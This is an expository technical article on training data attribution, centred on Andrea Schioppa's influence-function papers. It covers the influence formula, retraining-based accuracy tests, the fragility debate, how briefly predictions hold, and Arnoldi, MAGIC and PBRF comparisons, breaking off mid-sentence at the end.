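# Andrea Schioppa's influence-function research and the limits of training data attribution

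## What an influence score is and how its accuracy is tested

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for what a model does. If an image classifier mistakes a fish for a dog, an attribution method scores each training image by how much it pushed the model towards that mistake. People use these scores to explain predictions, find mislabelled examples and detect data planted by an attacker. The best-known method is the influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s that Koh and Liang (2017) applied to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Andrea Schioppa of Google DeepMind has written three papers on the method, the first two with co-authors. The 2022 paper made it run on larger models, the 2023 paper argued that its predictions hold only for a short stretch of further training, and the 2024 paper showed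 that common shortcuts distort the scores.

### The formula

A model's parameters, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes the curvature of that loss, which rises steeply when the parameters move in some directions and hardly at all in others.

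Suppose training has reached the minimum, $\hat\theta$. The gradients of all the examples cancel out there. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. Its gradient pushes the parameters, and they move by some amount $\Delta$ until the curvature pushes back equally hard, which happens when $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$. So $\Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. What people usually care about is the effect on a query, the test example or model output whose origin they want to find. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss gives Koh and Liang's formula:

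$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{query}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{query}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The influence score $\mathcal{I}$ is the rate at which the query's loss changes as training example $z$ is given extra weight $\epsilon$. Each of the $n$ training examples starts with weight $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in the query's loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

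The training example's gradient is large when the model still fits that example badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to get large scores. The query's gradient identifies which parameter changes affect the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A push along a flat direction moves them a long way because moving that way barely changes the loss on the other examples. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of the calculation for a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training 7 appeared helpful for recognising a test 7, although many were harmful.

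The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and shaped like a single bowl, and that training has reached the bottom. A neural network's loss has many minima, and people usually stop training before reaching one. The Hessian may also have zero eigenvalues, in which case it has no inverse, or negative ones, in which case the derivation's interpretation of the inverse no longer holds. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to every eigenvalue.

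### Reweighting is not removal

Even where every assumption holds, the formula does not give the exact effect of a removal. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which serves as a guess at each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The best guess is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10 should move the guess by $6\epsilon$. Removing the 10 means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/4$, so the formula predicts that the guess will fall by 1.5, to 2.5. It actually falls to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

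The exact answer for any weight is the curve $(4 + 10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, and the formula follows its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$. The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a small change as proportional to its size. Removing the 10 also removes its share of the loss's curvature, which leaves a Hessian of $3/4$. Dividing the estimated change of $-1.5$ by $3/4$ gives the correct change, $-2$. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) analyse this correction, called the one-step Newton approximation, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. It gives the exact parameters whenever the loss is quadratic, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every removal.

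The query's loss adds another error. If the query is the number 3, its loss at the old mean is 0.5, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower it by 1.5. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible. The guess actually moves from one above the 3 to one below it, so the loss does not change.

Removing one of four data points is a big change. In the mean example, the predicted move is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true one, so with a thousand points it would be only 0.1% too small. The error can be much larger when a large group is removed. Koh and colleagues removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from logistic regression models, whose loss does have the single-bowl shape. The predictions often got the size of the effect badly wrong, mostly by underestimating it, but they still ranked the groups well, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. So the gap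 between reweighting and removal cannot by itself explain a failure to rank single examples in a large dataset.

### Two tests by retraining

The obvious way to check an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the example and measuring how the query's loss changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that doing this for a whole training set of $n$ examples requires training $n + 1$ models, so in practice researchers test a few dozen examples. They then correlate the predicted effects with the measured ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how closely their rankings match.

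Koh and Liang found a close match for logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, they got a Pearson correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. They trained this network for 500,000 steps, then deleted each example in turn and continued from the finished weights for another 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch.

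The other difficulty is that training is noisy. A neural network starts from random parameters and runs through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. Deleting one of $n$ examples removes $1/n$ of the total weight. That share shrinks as the dataset grows, but the differences between runs may not. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small networks repeatedly, with and without each example, and tested whether the effect on each query differed from zero. When the random starting point varied, the average p-value (roughly, how easily chance alone would produce such an effect) was 0.331 for a set of 150 digits and 0.692 for 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. Both are far above the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though a single image should matter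 more than usual in such small training sets. Stable effects were rare among the pairs of training example and query.

Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, reports a leave-one-out check that took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples in a training set of 1,024 text sequences.

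The second test removes many examples at once, so that there is more effect to measure. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, the paper that introduced the attribution method of that name, defined the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each containing, say, half of it. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f$ on the query. For the method's prediction, add up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. Then compare the two orderings by Spearman correlation $\rho$:

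$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(z_{\text{query}};\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{z_i \in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big)$$

The final figure is the average over many queries. A method that ordered the retrained models perfectly would get 1, and one with no predictive value would get about 0. Since the subsets are random, the test covers the whole training set, whereas leave-one-out tests usually cover only the examples with the highest scores.

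Noise still affects the LDS, so evaluators train several models per subset and average the results. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained 20 models on each of 100 CIFAR-10 subsets, or 2,000 training runs. The remaining noise pulls the score towards zero. According to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026), the Pearson version of the score shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $R$ is the number of models per subset and $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. Vary and colleagues estimate a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for QNLI, a language task. With five models per subset, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI. A lower LDS on one dataset than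 on another may therefore reflect noisier training rather than worse attribution. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two models per subset and correct for it, which lets them reproduce the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

The LDS is a fair test of influence functions because they assume that the effects of individual training examples add up, but it can understate the accuracy of a predictor that allows for interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports one such predictor whose direct forecasts correlated at 0.738 with the retrained outputs while its LDS was only 0.386.

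### The fragility tests and the reply

The best-known negative result predates the LDS and comes from the leave-one-out test. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) asked whether Koh and Liang's success with one small network extended to bigger ones. Their "ground truth" again came from training further from the finished weights with one example left out.

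"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" first tests influence estimates on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, using a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The researchers trained the network for 60,000 steps, removed an example, and trained for 7,500 more. The Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, and without it the Hessian had no inverse until the researchers added damping. Greater depth and width also seemed to reduce the correlation, which fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when the network was widened from 8 to 50 units.

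For MNIST and CIFAR-10 the extra training lasted 6% of the original number of steps, and the comparison covered the 40 training examples with the highest influence on a query. These are the Spearman correlations that Basu and colleagues report for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
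| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement falls as the networks get bigger and deeper. The evidence for the advice to use weight decay is weaker, since agreement on CIFAR-10 was higher without it for both VGG networks and ResNet-18. Agreement also depends on the choice of query. For a test image of median loss, ResNet-50's correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.09 instead of 0.36.

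On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the team tested two queries and 50 training images for each. All correlations were below 0.15, but the measurements here were unreliable. When the team trained the original model for two more epochs with nothing removed, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph, so the ImageNet result is very weak evidence for or against influence functions.

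Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined these experiments and attributed much of the apparent fragility to the way researchers validate the scores. They repeated the Iris test 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. Unlike in the original experiment, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for that layer, so a problem that builds up across layers might not have appeared. Still, Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical test for the Iris trend, and it is hard to rely on that trend now.

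Epifano and colleagues also object to Spearman correlation. They show one case where predictions and measurements agree closely and another where they clearly differ, yet the correlation is about 0.85 in both. This matters less when the scores are used only to shortlist suspicious training examples, because that requires only the right order. Estimating how far the loss would rise requires scores of the right size as well.

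Their objection to the retraining step is more fundamental. On MNIST, the query's loss fluctuated during the extra training, which they interpreted as the model leaving the minimum where it had settled. The formula describes a small shift of that minimum, so if they are right, the test measures something else. Basu and colleagues had defended the shortcut by showing that it gave similar correlations to retraining from scratch. That comparison does not settle whether the shortcut is valid for large networks, where the effects of single examples are noisy under either procedure.

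Only the poor agreement in larger networks has held up from the fragility finding. In ten repeats on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues also found that the correlation dropped sharply once they moved beyond a small network. They dispute what the drop means, and they admit that they could not find exactly where the validation procedure fails. Some researchers have since changed the target to the proximal Bregman response function, which holds the model close to its present outputs and parameters. Schioppa and co-authors kept further training as the target and asked for how many steps a prediction stays accurate.

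## How long an influence prediction holds: Schioppa's analysis

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence functions to find which one causes the poor agreement with retraining. They found fixes for four. The fifth is that the effect of a small change to the data stays proportional to the size of the change, and they argue that this holds for only a limited number of training steps.

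### Four assumptions and their repairs

The textbook derivation assumes a strictly convex loss. Schioppa and colleagues prove that an invertible Hessian at the current parameters is enough. Under this condition, for any small change in an example's weight, exactly one nearby point has the same gradient under the new loss as the current parameters had under the old one. The classical formula gives the rate at which this point moves as the weight changes. If training has reached a local minimum, the nearby point is a local minimum of the new loss. The theorem does not require the gradient to be zero, so it also covers a model whose training stopped early.

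The Hessian often has no usable inverse, and the usual damping can be too weak to fix this. In the ResNet experiments, the regularisation was about 0.0001, far too small to cancel the most negative eigenvalue of about −5. The solution is to hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and work only with the remaining directions, which Schioppa's Arnoldi method does approximately.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the numerical solver. Conjugate gradient, the usual choice, assumes that every eigenvalue is positive, and its scores had a correlation of around zero with the measured effects. Conjugate residual, a related solver without that assumption, produced scores that did predict them. A poor choice of solver could therefore make influence functions appear to have no predictive power in a study.

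Even with a good inverse, the formula only locates a nearby stationary point, and nothing guarantees that retraining will arrive there. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed following the path of training instead. Each time training uses an example $z$, it moves the parameters a little way against that example's gradient. This changes the query's loss by an amount that depends on how well the two gradients align. Their method, TracIn, adds up these changes:

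$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{query}}) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_{\text{query}},\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of step $t$. A positive score means that training on $z$ lowered the query's loss. In practice, people sum over a few saved checkpoints or use only the last one. Neither approach requires a Hessian.

The trouble is that the steps of training are not independent. If a change at step 10 moves the parameters, every later step starts from a different place and follows a different gradient. TracIn's sum contains a single term for the change at step 10 and nothing for its knock-on effects. Schioppa and colleagues' second theorem supplies what is missing. Let $d_t$ be the shift in the parameters after $t$ steps, per unit of extra weight on the example. Written one step at a time, the theorem is

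$$d_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,d_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the example's gradient and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss at that step. TracIn keeps the last term and leaves out $H_t d_t$, the effect of earlier shifts on the current step. When the researchers retrained BERT, a language model, with plain gradient descent, TracIn predicted the parameters less accurately than the full formula for every perturbation they tried except the smallest, 0.0001.

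### What curvature does to the shift

A model with one parameter shows why the missing term matters. Let the learning rate be 0.1, the example's gradient 1 and the starting shift 0, and keep the curvature $h$ constant. The rule becomes $d_{t+1} = (1 - 0.1h)\,d_t - 0.1$, which gives these shifts:

| Steps | $h = 1$ | $h = 0$ | $h = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −0.41 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
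| 10 | −0.65 | −1.00 | −1.59 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −10.00 | about −13,780 |

With $h = 1$, the parameter starts at a minimum of the loss, and the shift settles at $-g/h = -1$, which matches the Hessian formula. With $h = 0$, the loss is flat and the shift grows steadily, as assumed in TracIn. With $h = -1$, the parameter starts at a maximum, and any small push moves it away faster and faster. The Hessian formula gives $+1$, which has the wrong sign. The new loss has a stationary point there, as the first theorem guarantees, but gradient descent moves away from it.

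After five steps the three shifts are still fairly close, so a simple comparison of gradients can predict the early effects of a change without information about curvature.

Schioppa and colleagues' third theorem puts a limit on how far two training runs can drift apart if one of them gives some examples extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\|\theta_{\epsilon,T} - \theta_{0,T}\| \le C\epsilon\, S\,\big(1 + e^{2AS}\big), \qquad S = \sum_{s<T}\eta_s$$

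$C$ limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. $S$ is the integrated learning rate, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. The bound grows exponentially with $S$ and is very loose. With $A = C = 1$ and 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it allows a drift of about 4.9 billion times $\epsilon$. The actual drift in the table is 13,780 times $\epsilon$ on the hill and $\epsilon$ in the bowl. The theorem alone therefore cannot show that real networks diverge quickly.

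### Divergence and fading in real networks

To test how long an influence prediction holds, Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, and trained a ResNet image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10. They fixed the order of the batches and all random choices, so that two runs differed only in the weight given to the chosen examples.

Schioppa and his colleagues first took a partly trained model, gave 16 training examples extra weight, and tracked the distance between this run and one without the extra weight. In both networks, the distance grew exponentially with the integrated learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, a straight line fitted the logarithm of the distance in the slower phase with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9.

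The growth rate also varied with $\epsilon$, from 30 to 130. If the shift were proportional to $\epsilon$, doubling $\epsilon$ would double the distance at every step and leave the growth rate unchanged. The variation in rates is therefore more direct evidence against the fifth assumption than the exponential growth is.

The second experiment tested predictions of the loss. The researchers chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples and computed influence scores at a checkpoint. They then continued training once for each training example, subtracting a hundredth of that example's loss from the training loss at every step. At each step, they could compare 512 changes in test loss with the 512 influence scores. They repeated the experiment with new examples, 25 times for BERT and 9 times for ResNet.

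For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and hovered around zero. For ResNet, it was never as high; TracIn's correlation peaked at about 0.3 and took longer to reach zero. The low peak seems to come from the architecture, since a vision transformer trained on the same images had a high peak. The correlation also faded for the vision transformer and for T5, another language model. Using a later BERT checkpoint did not prevent the fading, and averaging TracIn over three checkpoints slightly lowered the peak. The correlation faded more slowly when BERT was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

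### Correcting errors in fifty steps

If influence predictions hold only briefly, any extra training based on them has to be short. Schioppa and colleagues proposed fixing a model's wrong prediction with at most 50 steps of extra training on influential examples. One version takes the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction, relabels them with the query's correct label, and gives them extra weight. The other gives extra weight to the 50 examples that most oppose the wrong prediction and keeps their labels. As a baseline, the researchers relabelled random training examples that had the wrongly predicted label.

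On SST2, both versions corrected many more errors than the baseline. On CIFAR-10, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Training on the opposing examples was ineffective there because only 54% of them had the label the query needed.

Both datasets are mostly clean, so relabelling usually meant replacing a correct label with a wrong one. For a more realistic test, the team took 14 misclassified comments from a noisy dataset of toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments, and paired each with a mislabelled training comment that had a high influence score for the error. Training on the corrected comment fixed the prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. It also changed fewer other predictions (1.9% against 3.7%). These 14 hand-picked cases are limited evidence that the scores find examples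 on which a little more training has the desired effect. They don't show that those examples caused the errors.

### How much the fading test proves

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch is an incorrect test of influence functions, because no influence method can predict that far ahead. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion.

Fast growth does not by itself break a first-order approximation. In the one-parameter example, the shift is exactly proportional to $\epsilon$ at every step, even on the hill. For any fixed length of training, the bound in the third theorem is also proportional to $\epsilon$. Proportionality fails when the shift is large enough to move the parameters into a region with different curvature. Suppose the curvature stays at −1 only within a distance of 1. After 10 steps, any $\epsilon$ up to about 0.6 keeps the shift within that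 distance, but after 100 steps $\epsilon$ has to be below about 0.00007. The approximation still works for small enough changes, but they must be smaller the longer training runs.

In the fading test, the researchers changed an image's weight by 1/100, which is fairly large. If the batch loss is an average, as is usual, removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images changes its weight by only 1/50,000. An effect 500 times weaker should stay proportional to the weight change for longer.

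The test also used scores computed at the starting checkpoint, not the path-aware derivative from the second theorem. Those scores can become outdated simply because the gradients and curvature change during training. The fading therefore shows that scores from one checkpoint stop being predictive, but it doesn't show whether a first-order method that follows the whole path would do better.

Fading could explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found in large networks, since the predictions may have stopped holding by the end of the further training. But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement was still high for the small Iris and MNIST networks after thousands of further steps. Both networks used weight decay, which adds curvature and so makes a shift more likely to settle, as it does in the bowl. Basu and colleagues measured only the end point,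 so their results cannot distinguish a prediction that faded from one that was never accurate. The ResNet peak of 0.3 makes the second possibility plausible for their larger networks.

### Following the whole path

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed the derivative that the fading test left out. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, trained the model, and worked backwards through the run to get the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example. They checked the predictions with the linear datamodeling score, retraining with a random 1% of the data missing. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for about 600 steps, the score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

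These predictions cover an entire training run, so a first-order method can predict much further ahead than Schioppa and colleagues claimed. But MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom modify them or start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps. In effect they make the fifth assumption hold, which supports Schioppa and colleagues' diagnosis but undercuts their conclusion about retraining. Accuracy still declines as the share of missing data rises towards 20%, and each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

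MAGIC predicts what would have happened to one particular model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) ask how removing an example would shift the range of models that training could produce from different random choices. They study the same step-by-step rule as Schioppa and colleagues and prove that, if training converges to a local minimum, the shift converges to the value given by the Hessian formula, apart from a component along flat directions. They expect the shift to diverge at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. These results match the bowl and the hill in the one-parameter example. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, and it excludes examples that push along flat directions, because their effect would keep growing, as in the $h = 0$ column.

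On a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training. This is reassuring about large networks only to the extent that they settle in minima, and Schioppa and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that they usually end at saddle points. The theorem also compares two first-order estimates with each other, so it cannot show that either matches the result of retraining.

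In a leave-one-out retraining test by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, predictions for individual runs barely correlated with the measured outputs, but the averages over many random seeds correlated clearly. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than invalid. In another test, they removed 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 to improve an image transformer. Choosing the images by scores averaged over ten seeds raised accuracy more than choosing them separately for each seed. They argue that fixing the seed does not make training predictable, because removing an example can change when all the others appear, and chaotic training can then carry the model to a different region of parameter space. MAGIC avoids the reordering by setting an example's weight to zero while keeping its place in the batch, and its smoothness requirement limits the chaos.

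Standard training usually has neither safeguard. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate path-following methods are there. They removed one example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the change in loss with the prediction. All their models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that most large models use, whereas earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW that also tracks how a change affects the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. These are the Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried:

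| Model and data | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the wrong optimiser in the formula clearly makes the predictions less accurate, and this may partly explain the fading in BERT, which Schioppa and colleagues trained with Adam. The predictions got worse when they rescaled the gradients to allow for Adam, but rescaling at one checkpoint cannot capture how a change passes through Adam's running averages.

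Even with the right optimiser, the error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. On MNIST, when only a few steps remained, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate. Schioppa and colleagues described the same pattern, and here it appears in a method that follows the training path. Part of the error over many steps may instead come from the efficient method that Deng and colleagues extend, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that cannot represent negative curvature.

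Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On MNIST, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors, so a developer could use them to judge which scores are still reliable. When the researchers used the scores to choose training data during a run, looking ahead 5 steps worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001, and 25 steps, the longest they tried, at 0.0001.

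## How Schioppa's Arnoldi method, EK-FAC and TRAK compute scores

An attribution method can give misleading scores because it computes its formula inaccurately or because the formula measures something other than what the user wants to know. More computing power helps only with the first problem. To tell which problem a method has, readers need to know what quantity it is meant to compute and what its developers checked it against.

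Influence scores are hard to compute because of the Hessian. For a model with 300 million parameters, this matrix has 90 quadrillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. But a computer can multiply the Hessian by a vector without writing the matrix out, using roughly as much computation as a gradient requires. LiSSA, the solver Koh and Liang used, combines many of these Hessian-vector products to apply the inverse to one gradient, and must start again for every new gradient.

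### Arnoldi iteration keeps the steepest directions

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021; conference version 2022) do the heaviest computation once per model. They repeatedly multiply a random vector by the Hessian. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions of greatest curvature, so the sequence soon turns towards them. After each step, they subtract any overlap with the earlier vectors to keep the directions perpendicular. After 200 steps, a 200-by-200 matrix describes the curvature in the space these vectors span, and its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are easy to compute. They keep the $k$ eigenvectors $e_i$ whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are largest in absolute value, with $k$ between 10 and 100 in most of their tests.

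Along an eigenvector, the Hessian only multiplies by a number, so inverting it means dividing by that number:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{query}}) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\big(e_i^\top \nabla L(z_{\text{query}})\big)\big(e_i^\top \nabla L(z)\big)}{\lambda_i}$$

For the largest model, a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, finding the top 200 eigenvalues took 15 hours on a single four-core TPU. After that, each new score needs only $k$ numbers per example.

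Oddly, Arnoldi iteration keeps the steepest directions, even though dividing by $\lambda_i$ gives the flattest ones the most weight. Suppose a model has two directions, with curvatures 10 and 0.1, and both gradients have a component of 1 along each. Ignoring the sign, the exact score is $0.1 + 10 = 10.1$. Keeping only the steep direction gives 0.1.

Schioppa and colleagues give two arguments for dropping the flat directions anyway. Noise in the estimated curvature produces an error whose variance grows as $1/\lambda^2$, so the flat directions are also the least reliable. They also prove that leaving these directions out changes the quadratic approximation of the loss very little. But that theorem limits only the error in the loss, and the example shows that the error in the score can still be huge. Arnoldi scores are best understood as predictions for a model whose parameters can move only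 along its steepest directions. This restriction can be useful. On a network with 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, Arnoldi iteration with enough directions found mislabelled digits better than the exact inverse did, probably because eigenvalues close to zero make the exact inverse unstable.

### The Arnoldi tests measure data cleaning

Finding mislabelled examples was the main test in the paper. It uses self-influence, the score an example gets when it is also the query, which tends to be high for mislabelled examples. The researchers gave wrong labels to 20% of a small MNIST training set and ranked the images by self-influence. Average precision is 100 when all the mislabelled images come first:

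| Method | Average precision | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 98.7 | 42 s |
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 95.0 | 4,900 s |
| TracIn, last checkpoint only | 94.0 | 5 s |
| Random projection, 100 directions | 93.9 | 1.9 s |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 92.9 | 1.9 s |

TracIn and LiSSA did slightly better than Arnoldi iteration but took longer to score the images. The 1.9 seconds don't include the initial curvature estimate, which took about 353 seconds and is only done once, so TracIn was quicker overall on a dataset this small. Arnoldi iteration saves time when there are millions of examples to score. Random projection, which doesn't use curvature, did just as well here, so the test is a poor measure of the inverse Hessian's accuracy.

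Curvature seemed to matter more in machine translation. When the researchers shuffled the translations of 256 sentence pairs out of 4,096, Arnoldi iteration with 20 directions reached an average precision of 54.4, compared with 28.0 for random projection. They then scored Paracrawl, a noisy collection of 100 million German-English sentence pairs from the web, and trained new models on the pairs with the lowest self-influence. BLEU measures how closely a model's translations match human ones:

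| Training data | BLEU, random projection | BLEU, Arnoldi |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanest 1% | 8.7 | 19.6 |
| Cleanest 5% | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Cleanest 10% | 28.6 | 30.8 |

Training on all the data gave 17.8, so random projection alone accounts for 10.8 of the 13 points gained with the cleanest 10%. Simple filtering rules gave 22.6. The cleanest 1% was mostly very short phrases, from which the model probably learned too little.

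These results are useful for cleaning a dataset. But no one removed a single example and measured the effect on a different query, so the results don't show whether Arnoldi scores predict the outcome of retraining.

### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, did remove single examples and retrain. They moved from full retraining to the influence estimate one change at a time and measured how far each change shifted the network's outputs. This splits the mismatch into five parts:

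- The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and continuing from the finished ones.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts like a spring that pulls the parameters back towards their present values.
- The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stopped early. Further training then changes the model even if nobody removes anything.
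- *Linearisation error* comes from treating the effect as proportional to the change in weight.
- *Solver error* comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

In every neural network they tried, the three gaps outweighed the two errors. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately answer a different question, which they wrote down as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If $\theta^s$ are the present parameters and $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the output on training input $x_i$, the PBRF is

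$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f(\theta,x_i), f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's current outputs, and the last penalises changes to its parameters. The middle term gives example $z$ extra weight, or removes the example when $\epsilon = -1/n$. $D$ is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs.

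In the earlier example of guessing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose training stopped at a guess of 5, before reaching the mean of 4. Removing the 10 and continuing training lowers the guess by 3, to 2, but further training would have lowered it by 1 even with nothing removed. The PBRF leaves out this extra training and, with no damping, gives a fall of 1.67. The influence function predicts a fall of 1.25, which is much closer to the PBRF's 1.67 than to the fall of 3 from removing the 10 and training further.

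Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. They deleted 20 training images one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three targets:

| Network | Retraining from scratch (Pearson) | Further training (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
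| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so the differences between networks in the retraining columns mean little. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be chance, but it is partly to be expected, because the influence formula with damping is the first-order approximation of the PBRF. The high correlations show that the approximation and the solver work, but not that the PBRF is useful. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which doesn't require an exact forecast of retraining.

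Their list overlaps with the assumptions that Schioppa and colleagues examined a year later, but the two papers respond differently:

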